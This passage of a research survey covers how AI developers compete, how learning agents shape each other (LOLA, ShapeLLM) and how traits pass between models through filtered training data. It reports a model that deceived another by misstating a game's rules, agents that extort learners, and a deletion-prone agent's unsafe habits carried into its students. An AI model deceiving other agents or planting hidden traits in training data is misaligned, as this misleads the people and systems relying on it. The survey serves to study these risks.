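where *ω* is openness, *δ* sets the original developer's share of revenue and *c* sets the running costs. With *δ* = 0.4 and *c* = 1.4, the improvement is largest at an openness of 0.3. It falls to zero at 0.6, and above that the specialist abandons the project.

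*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, to make a preliminary estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. Jamison and Yu attribute the rest to future benefits, because owners can learn from what others build and use it to improve their next models. But they infer the size of these benefits by assuming that owners chose the most profitable level of openness, so a company that published its weights to improve its reputation or hurt a competitor would appear to expect the same long-run gains.

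### Competition and diversity

Models in earlier sections grew alike under fixed retraining rules, but companies have a reason to differ if customers value novelty. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI tools to make content and earn less when others make the same thing. These producers are customers of AI developers, but their choices determine which tools succeed.

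Suppose two players each make one of two outputs, worth 1.0 and 0.8, and split the value if they make the same one. A player without competition would always make the better output. Now let the other player make it with probability *p*. Making it too earns 1 − *p*/2 on average, and making the other output earns 0.8(1 + *p*)/2. If players mix the two outputs in equilibrium, both must earn the same:

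1 − *p*/2 = 0.8(1 + *p*)/2, which gives *p* = 2/3.

The players earn 0.67 each on average, or 1.33 in total. The total would be 1.36 if each made the better output with probability 5/9. Players choose the better output too often because they ignore how much their choice reduces the other's earnings. Raghavan proves that, in general, more competition makes outputs more diverse, but still less diverse than would be best for everyone together. With three players, the probability that each makes the better output falls to 0.60. The total value in equilibrium is always at least half of the best possible total.

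The choice of tool matters in this model because a user can change how often a tool gives each output but not which output it gives most often. Two players with the same tool can therefore earn at most 1.4 in total, when one always produces the better output and the other produces each output half the time. If one player switches to a tool that gives the 0.8 output most often, they can each produce a different output and earn 1.8 in total. A tool that looks worse in isolation can therefore win customers in a crowded market.

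Raghavan tested the theory on Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S, and are penalised for giving the same answer as someone else. Simulated players used six small language models and could change only how random the answers were. As the theory predicted, players benefited from more randomness when they faced more competition. With no competitors, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, but Phi-3.5 scored higher with many players because it could produce a wider range of valid answers.

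This supports the theory in a game designed to reward novelty. Raghavan goes further and suggests that homogenisation is unlikely to persist in competitive markets. That seems doubtful where customers all want the same right answer, as they often do in programming or medicine.

### A larger choice of models

Many companies license a model instead of building one. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) therefore analyzes a market in which each platform chooses one model from a common pool. Each group of users goes to the platform whose model scores best for that group, and tied platforms split the group equally. A platform's payoff is its share of users times the score those users receive.

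A larger pool of models can make users worse off. In the example below, two platforms serve two groups of equal size. The scores of models 1 and 2 come from the paper, while those of model 3 are invented to reproduce the paper's result.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| **Model 2** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **Model 3** | 0.92 | 0.76 |

With only models 1 and 2 available, one platform serves group A with model 1 and earns 0.45, and the other serves group B with model 2 and earns 0.40. This is an equilibrium because either platform would earn less if it switched to the other's model. Users receive an average score of 0.85. Once model 3 arrives, both platforms adopt it. A platform that kept model 2 for group B would earn 0.40, but it earns 0.42 by adopting model 3 and splitting all users evenly with its rival. The average score falls to 0.84.

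Some markets have no equilibrium unless platforms randomize their choice of model. Imagine three equal groups of users and three models. The first model scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three groups, the second scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, and the third scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The second model beats the first in two groups, the third beats the second in two, and the first beats the third in two. Two platforms would keep switching models forever, as in rock, paper, scissors.

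Wei and colleagues say that all platforms can settle on one model if it is the best for a large enough group, but their formula for how large is wrong in some cases. Suppose one model scores 0.1 with the main group and 0.9 with everyone else, while a second model scores 0 and 1.0 respectively. Under their formula, a main group of two thirds is large enough. But if two platforms both use the first model, each earns 0.18, and either could earn 0.33 by switching to the second.

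Wei and colleagues also ran simulations with image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Adding a distinctive model increased diversity, but adding a strong model similar to the existing leader reduced it. More platforms generally helped users, though never enough to reach the best possible outcome. The images were real outputs of trained models, but the researchers invented the users' preferences, so the results don't show how real customers behave.

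### When users would be better off without the model

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models competition between an AI company and a question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow. The company's answers become more outdated until it retrains its model, and the forum becomes less useful as people leave. Users can end up worse off than if the AI service had never existed. The paper is named after a result about road networks, in which adding a road can make everyone's journey longer.

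In the example, the forum is worth 1 to each user if everyone uses it. The AI model is worth 3 when newly trained and loses half its value every round. If the company never retrains it, users gain at first, but after six rounds their total benefit falls below what the forum alone would have given them. In the long run, about a third of users still choose the worthless model in each round, because choices are partly random and a forum with fewer users is less attractive. The average benefit settles at about 0.43.

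A company would choose not to retrain if retraining cost more than the returning users were worth. With the costs in the example, the most profitable plan is to train seven times in 20 rounds, which leaves users better off than with the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the most profitable plan can be harmful, but they don't prove that it usually is. They assume all the payoffs, and the forum in their model can't respond, for example by selling its data.

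Their model also leaves out the forum's role as a source of training data. If people stop writing answers there, future AI models lose fresh human text. Synthetic data creates a similar problem, because a developer whose model fills the web with text makes training data worse for everyone but bears only part of the harm. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) proposes a subsidy for human data but only sketches its proofs. Its formula also gives a smaller subsidy when model collapse does more harm, though the subsidy should be larger.

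## What happens when one learning system adapts to another

The economic models of developers' choices mostly assume that each company can work out its best response, but a learning system has to discover which actions work best by trying them and updating on the results. This works in a fixed environment, where past results are a fair sample of future ones. When a rival is also learning, past results become outdated as the rival changes its policy. The rival also learns from the system's behaviour, so the system can sometimes influence how the rival changes, which researchers call opponent shaping.

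### Learners that chase each other

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which learners fail to settle. Two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose each player makes the best reply to the other's last move. If both start with heads, the matcher stays with heads and the other player switches to tails. The matcher then switches to tails too, and the other player goes back to heads. After four rounds they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever.

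Learning more gradually does not help. Let *x* be the matcher's probability of heads minus 1/2, and *y* the same for the other player. The matcher's average payoff is 4*xy* and the other player's is −4*xy*. If each player follows the slope of its own payoff in steps of size *a*, then

*x* changes by 4*ay*, and *y* changes by −4*ax*.

With infinitely small steps, *x*² + *y*² never changes, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With finite steps they spiral away from it, and at *a* = 0.1 the distance grows by 7.7% per step until the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

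Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a large family of learning rules cycles in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different rules from the family. The proof covers smooth, continuous learning. Cycling also seems to occur in real markets. According to Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, bids in frequent online advertising auctions cycle and look as if algorithms made them.

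### What no-regret learning guarantees

A learner's regret after *n* rounds is

(total payoff of the best single action in hindsight − the learner's total payoff) / *n*.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret shrinks to zero or below as *n* grows, whatever the other players do. A standard example is exponential weights, which picks each action with probability proportional to (1 + *ε*) raised to that action's total payoff so far. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen *ε*, its average regret is at most 2√(ln *k*/*n*), or about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

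This guarantee requires randomness. In matching pennies, a rival that always responds to the matcher's last move will show the opposite of the matcher's last coin. A matcher who knows this can show the opposite too and win every round. The rival then loses 1 per round, although either fixed choice would have broken even against this alternating matcher, so its regret is 1 per round. Hartline shows that every deterministic algorithm has a weakness of this kind.

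When all players have vanishing regret, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' moves. If a mediator drew a combination of moves from it and told each player its own part, no player would gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always make the same move. The no-regret condition is the same requirement applied to the record of past rounds. The four-round cycle in matching pennies satisfies it, since each player averages 0 and would also have averaged 0 with any fixed move.

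So the guarantee applies only to average play, and the players' moves may never settle. In two-player zero-sum games, the average frequency of each player's moves approaches a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the guarantee can be very weak. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that in some coarse correlated equilibria, every move played is worse than some alternative, whatever the other player does.

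### Committing against a learner

In the next game, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the row player in either column, and the column player's best response to Up is Left, so the row player gets 1 at the Nash equilibrium. If the row player commits to Down, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 2. The row player can do better still by committing to play Up with a probability *p* between 0 and 1/2. The column player then gets *p* on average from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so it still chooses Right. The row player gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average, which approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches 1/2.

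Against a learner, the row player can play the same mixture every round without announcing it, and the column player will learn from its own results to choose Right. More generally, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that if none of the learner's actions is redundant, the other player can, given enough rounds, get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing publicly.

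The row player needs a more cautious mixture in a short game. If *p* = 0.49, choosing Left lowers the column player's payoff by only 0.02 a round, so the column player could choose Left 83% of the time and stay within a regret bound of 0.017. At *p* = 0.4, choosing Left lowers its payoff by 0.2, so it can do so at most 8% of the time. Each such round lowers the row player's payoff by 2, which leaves the row player with an average of at least 2.23 over 10,000 rounds.

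A row player could also average 2.5 per round by deception, playing Down for the first half of the game and Up for the second. Many common algorithms, including exponential weights, mostly play whichever action has earned the most so far. Right builds up a lead while the row player plays Down, and Up erases it only at the end of the game, so such a learner would keep choosing Right. The row player would earn 2 per round in the first half and 3 in the second. Deng and colleagues proved that no strategy can beat the Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions.

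With three actions, deception can pay. Their example is essentially this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player can't earn more than 0 by committing, because the learner switches to Middle if Bottom is more likely than Top. Suppose the row player instead chooses Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000. Left leads by 10 points after the first half, and ten rounds of Bottom erase that lead. The learner then moves to Right, which has a total of 0. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total is about 1,000 points behind and catches up only at the end. Until then, the row player earns 2 a round, for an average of 0.99 over the whole game.

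The learner has almost no regret here, since no single action would have done noticeably better over all 2,000 rounds. It does have swap regret, which measures how much more it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained it nearly 1,000 points. An opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value against an algorithm with vanishing swap regret in this kind of game. Hartline explains that such an algorithm starts a fresh record when it changes actions, so Middle's advantage would show up in its record soon after it moved to Right. The drawback is that it learns more slowly when there are many actions.

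Kolumbus and Nisan found in 2022 that owners of learning agents can also gain by misreporting payoffs to their own agents. Suppose both players in the first game leave their choices to agents, and the row player's owner reports that Down has a payoff of 4 in either column. The agent learns to play Down, the other agent learns to play Right, and the owner gets 2 instead of 1. The false report works as a commitment because Down is the agent's best choice under the payoffs it was given.

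### Learning with the opponent's next step in view

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this kind of foresight into a learning rule called LOLA. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that set two players' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected total payoffs. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats *θ*₂ as fixed and moves uphill:

*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *a*∇₁*V*₁,

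where ∇₁ is the slope with respect to *θ*₁ and *a* is the step size. A LOLA player instead tries to raise the payoff it will have after its opponent's next step, *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂). It assumes that the opponent is naive, so that Δ*θ*₂ = *b*∇₂*V*₂. If this step is small,

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂) ≈ *V*₁ + (Δ*θ*₂)ᵀ∇₂*V*₁.

The opponent's step depends on *θ*₁, because the first player's policy helps determine what the opponent finds profitable. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update:

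*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *a*[∇₁*V*₁ + *b*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂].

The new term multiplies how much the first player gains when the opponent's policy shifts by how far the first player can influence that shift. LOLA omits the dependence of ∇₂*V*₁ on *θ*₁.

In matching pennies, the new term is −16*bx*, which pulls the matcher back toward even odds. A corresponding term pulls *y* back for the other player. With *a* and *b* both at 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by 7% per step instead of growing by 7.7%. Foerster and colleagues found a similar contrast in a repeated version of the game where players could react to the previous round. LOLA players ended at the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, and naive players in none.

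The extra term does not help in a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1), it pushes the players even harder toward defection. It helps in the repeated game because a player can make its cooperation depend on the opponent's last move, which changes what the opponent learns to do.

Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for the player who cooperated. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and mostly learned something like tit for tat. The table shows average payoffs for each pairing, with the row player first.

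| | Opponent is naive | Opponent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better of these two learning rules for a developer, whichever one its rival picks. A more elaborate version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, did slightly worse against LOLA than LOLA did against itself. This is only modest evidence against an arms race, because Foerster and colleagues did not test methods that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA, leaving that for future work.

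### LOLA's faults and its successors

LOLA requires access to its opponent's parameters and learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues made it estimate the parameters from observed behaviour in a more complex coin-collecting game, cooperation became less reliable. Players picked up coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with 80% when they had access to the parameters.

LOLA players also misjudge each other, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each player expects to shape the other without being shaped. In the two-firm market from the first section, the Nash equilibrium was 24 units each. At that point neither firm can raise its profit by changing only its own output, but under LOLA each firm produces more so that its rival will learn to produce less. If both firms do this, each assuming that its rival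 has a step size of 1, they settle at about 24.9 units and earn 426 each instead of 432.

According to *LOQA* (2024), Stable Opponent Shaping combines LOLA with a more cautious rule that has strong convergence guarantees, while COLA is meant to remove the mismatch between how each player assumes the other learns and how the other actually learns. Both of these later methods still require knowledge of the opponent's learning rule.

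M-FOS drops that requirement by treating the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. An outer agent observes how the opponent changes over many episodes and adjusts an inner agent that makes the moves. A later method, SHAPER, merges the two agents into a single recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. Neither design fits the transformer networks used in current language models.

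### ShapeLLM

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, puts the shaper's memory into its prompt. Before each move, the shaper reads the previous round's result and a count of each outcome so far.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". One model, an ordinary learner, updated its weights by reinforcement learning after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after a trial of five episodes and was trained to maximize total payoff over the whole trial. It could therefore lose points early on if this changed the opponent in a way that raised the total. Training lasted 200 to 300 epochs, and each pair then played 100 test games.

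Four of the games were standard. In chicken, if only one player swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3, but if neither swerves, both get −5. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt the stag together and 1 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The fifth row in the table is a prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation raised from 3 to 6.

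| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Modified prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

One language model, the shaper, steered another's learning, and the payoffs determined the direction. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected almost all the time while its opponent kept cooperating. It reached this point by first cutting its cooperation sharply, then holding it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reducing it further. In the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome, the shaper led the opponent to that outcome. It brought about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only after the researchers changed its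 payoff. Rewarding it for the sum of both players' payoffs did not work, because the stable outcome was then for the shaper to cooperate and the opponent to defect.

Extra information alone did not produce the steering. When an ordinary learner received counts of past outcomes within each episode, it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to gain in chicken, but changing the opponent's action labels, and thereby its initial habits, shifted the advantage to the opponent. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma to 3.50.

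These opponents were much easier to exploit than a no-regret learner would be. The victim in the prisoner's dilemma earned 0.10 a round when constant defection would have earned at least 1, and the victim in matching pennies lost nearly every round when random play would have broken even. One likely reason is that a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would earn more. In matching pennies, the researchers also cut the ordinary learners' learning rate to a tenth of the usual value, because these learners otherwise became predictable even without a shaper. Learning more slowly probably made them easier to track.

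The shaper's training settings varied by game and sometimes by opponent, and each shaper faced the same opponent in testing as in training. The experiments therefore don't show that a shaper could exploit a learner it hadn't trained against. The players also couldn't talk to each other, and communication might make shaping easier or harder.

### When both sides can shape or retaliate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. LOLA would need too much computation for this, because the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. They instead used Advantage Alignment, which changes only how training scores each action. Training favours actions that help the other player if the agent has done better than expected in recent rounds, and actions that hurt the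 other player if the agent has done worse.

In the hardest game tested, two players divide coins. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither knows at first which of them has the higher value. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, and greedy pairs earned 27.5 each per round. Pairs trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 each, out of a maximum of about 50.

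A model with 7 billion parameters also learned to exploit a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at low reasoning effort. The smaller model sometimes misstated the rules to persuade the larger one that it deserved the coins. When Piche and colleagues trained new models against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the models learned to cooperate because the agent punished greed.

The method failed in two of eight training runs, which ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts with a model from another family. It also requires each agent's trainer to see the other agent's payoffs, which rival companies would probably not allow.

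In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation can emerge without a special shaping rule. They trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against simple opponents with random fixed policies. Because the models didn't know whom they faced, they learned to work out the opponent's policy during the game and adapt to it.

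This adaptability made them exploitable. A new model trained against a frozen one learned to extort it by making cooperation the frozen model's best reply while keeping a larger share of the payoff. But when two extorting models trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation until both cooperated. Models that knew their opponent's identity in advance, or trained only against another learner, ended in mutual defection. These results and ShapeLLM's suggest that shaping is most dangerous when only one side can do it. The evidence for cooperation between shapers comes mostly from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players have a lot to gain from cooperating.

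### Developers who retrain every few months

In their policy-gradient experiments, Foerster and colleagues keep the players' policies fixed while the players collect data, then update the policies afterwards. They compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose developer periodically retrains the driving policy on data from the road. A language model developer that retrains every few months on data its rivals can influence is in a similar position, and some of the theory applies there too.

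Commitment is the most useful game-theoretic idea here. If a rival trains its next model on months of interactions with a company's system, a policy the system followed throughout can influence that model without being announced. For example, if a bank's system always rejects a certain bargaining tactic, other developers' agents may learn to avoid it.

The three-action game also suggests that a developer that judges its options by all the data collected so far could be slow to notice a change in a rival's behaviour, and that a rival could deliberately build up a misleading record. The swap-regret idea suggests that the developer could partly protect itself by judging each of its policies only by results from the periods when that policy was in use.

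If each retraining counts as one round, there are too few rounds for the long-run guarantees to be useful. After eight quarterly retrainings, the regret bound for two actions is still 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shapers have the same problem. If a rival had to update its model 200 times before a shaper learned to steer it, quarterly retraining would take 50 years. A shaper could practise on simulated rivals instead, but its success would then depend on how closely they matched the real one. The theory fits better for agents that make thousands of decisions between retrainings and see what each one earned, as pricing and bidding agents often do.

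Finding the right commitment can take even longer than exploiting a known one. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of actions when the learner favours whatever has earned the most so far. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that no method of finding the right commitment during play works against every no-regret learner, although some methods work when the leader knows more about the learner's algorithm. Developers rarely know this much about their rivals' algorithms, and rivals may change their training methods between models.

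Most training text also lacks the payoff information that these learning rules use. A web page written by a rival's model doesn't show what the rival earned from it, and a student that imitates the page isn't choosing the action with the best record. A company could still influence such a student through the text it publishes, but the theorems about regret would not predict the result.

Most of these results involve one leader and one learner, while an AI company usually has several rivals. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value. The learners' moves can become correlated in ways the leader's commitment doesn't control.

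## Experiments on traits passed from one model to another through training data

A student model that imitates a rival's text may pick up the rival's opinions, working habits or tolerance for risk as well as its skills, even from answers about unrelated subjects. Similarity between released models is poor evidence of this, because rival models share so much other training data. Researchers have therefore built teachers with a known trait, trained students on their outputs, and compared those students with students of teachers that lacked the trait.

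### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love a certain animal, such as owls. The teacher then continued thousands of short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437 and 362, it might add 654, 823 and 571. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the animal the teacher had been told to love. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

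The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which a Qwen model that had hardly ever named cats did so 87% of the time after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats. But the effect doesn't occur for every animal. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* counts 7 successes among 18 animals in the original results.

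Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal whoever wrote them, so a fair test also needs control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) included these controls in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average shift that the instruction caused in the teacher's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Training on the teacher's lists shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. In the control students, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

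Besides teachers with favourite animals, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to behave harmfully. Its students also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary.

### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started as the same model, and they gave a mathematical reason. As a toy example, suppose a model's preference for owls equals a weight *u*, and its tendency to write a certain number equals *u* + *v*. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *u* to 1, so its tendency to write the number also rises to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to match that tendency. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises *u* and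 *v* equally until they add up to 1, so the student ends with *u* = 1/2, half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them. In a differently built model, the tendency might depend on *v* and a third weight, and the student could then match it without changing *u*.

The general argument works the same way. Let *δ* be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J(*x*) be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the output for input *x*. The two models' outputs then differ by about J(*x*)*δ*. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size *a*, moves the student's weights by

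*a* × average of J(*x*)ᵀJ(*x*)*δ*.

Multiplying this step by *δ* gives *a* times the average of |J(*x*)*δ*|², which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't establish how far the student will move, and it assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change in weights. It doesn't directly cover a teacher that has the same weights as the student and was only given an instruction. For that case, the finding of Blank and colleagues suggests that an instruction acts much like a fixed addition to the teacher's activations, which a student can learn to reproduce.

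Shared starting weights help a lot but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used 160-million-parameter Pythia models, whose starting weights and training data order they could vary separately. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs |
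|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Training on number lists can pass a preference between unrelated models, but the effect is usually weak. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, which a commercial developer would not accept.

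### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most researchers who study open models fine-tune them with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, because it is cheap. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (*α*/*r*)BA,

where *α* scales the correction and the rank *r* is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

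In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this shortcut produces the whole effect. In one test, a Qwen student asked about animals named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. When the researchers removed that text before asking about animals, the student named wolves 13% of the time.

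Lawrence Feng replied in July with *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, and he and his colleagues published a fuller study in November. They pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training update) for every rank, although low ranks need larger updates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 lists, it also acquired a strong preference. Repeating a small set of lists 40 times was a poor substitute for new ones.

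This refutes the claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model. But LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce, and Feng and colleagues' main results use whichever learning rate brought out the trait most, whereas a developer would normally choose the rate that gives the best performance on the task.

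The finding about context still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt used in training and did not check whether the preference survives a change of prompt. A company that distils a rival's model would probably deploy the student with its own prompts.

### Opinions in ordinary answers

Experiments with ordinary text are closer to the situation of rival companies, which rarely train on each other's random numbers and whose models usually have different starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers used normal-looking text to pass a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues note that text of this kind contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot. Some transfer between families may therefore come from hints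 that filtering missed.

It is harder to see how the answer to a school maths problem could hint at a model's preferences. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama teachers to favour one of two groups' answers to American opinion surveys, with the groups divided by party, education or religion. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or maths, and small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students trained on the answers. On average, students of opposing teachers then leaned in opposite directions, relative to each other, on the survey questions for every dataset and student model. Because both students in each pair had trained on answers to the same kind of task, a general effect of fine-tuning can't explain the difference between them.

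### Agents that learned to delete

Such traits are more dangerous in agents, which act as well as talk. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, until it deleted things readily. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained a student built on the same Llama model on the remaining plans.

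The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action. A second test used a simulated system in which the agent could look around before acting and its actions took effect. The matched control was a student whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion. The other control was a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks.

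| | Deletion-prone teacher | Matched control | Random control | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single plan: destructive action first** | 35.5% | 6.9% | 16.4% | 1.2% |
| **Simulated system: destructive action first** | 24.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| **Simulated system: something destroyed by the end** | 33.9% | 11.2% | 5.4% | 6.4% |

In the main result, shown in the first row, the rate rose by 34.3 percentage points, from 1.2% to 35.5%. The teacher's tendency to delete explains only part of that rise, since even random harmless training raised the rate to 16.4%. Dang and colleagues think such training teaches a student to act immediately, sometimes destructively. When agents could investigate first, both controls stayed close to the untrained model, while the deletion-prone teacher's student remained 20.0 points above the matched control. This 20.0-point difference is a better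 estimate of trait transfer than the 34.3-point rise.

Both figures are uncertain. Three training runs that differed only in their random seeds gave first-row rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A language model then reviewed the filtered plans and found one bad plan among 1,200. Deleting it and retraining raised the 8.8% student's rate to 27.8%. A developer who repeated this experiment once could find a serious problem or almost none. The evidence for transfer between model families is even weaker. Qwen students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for untrained Qwen, but one of the three runs gave 3.6%, and the study reports no matched control for that pair.

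The filter may have passed on information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, but almost none of the controls' plans. The remaining tasks were therefore those for which this teacher's plans included no deletion, a pattern that nobody could detect by reading the plans one at a time. This can't fully explain the transfer, because the filter removed much less with larger models and the trait still transferred. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students still complied at least 97% of the time in nearly every test.

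### Imprinting

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested the setup closest to ordinary distillation between companies. They made two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B by fine-tuning it on 22 scenarios, each with a harmful and a harmless continuation. One version became more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other less willing. Both versions and the original model then answered science and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and only to questions that all three models had answered correctly. The resulting training sets covered identical questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

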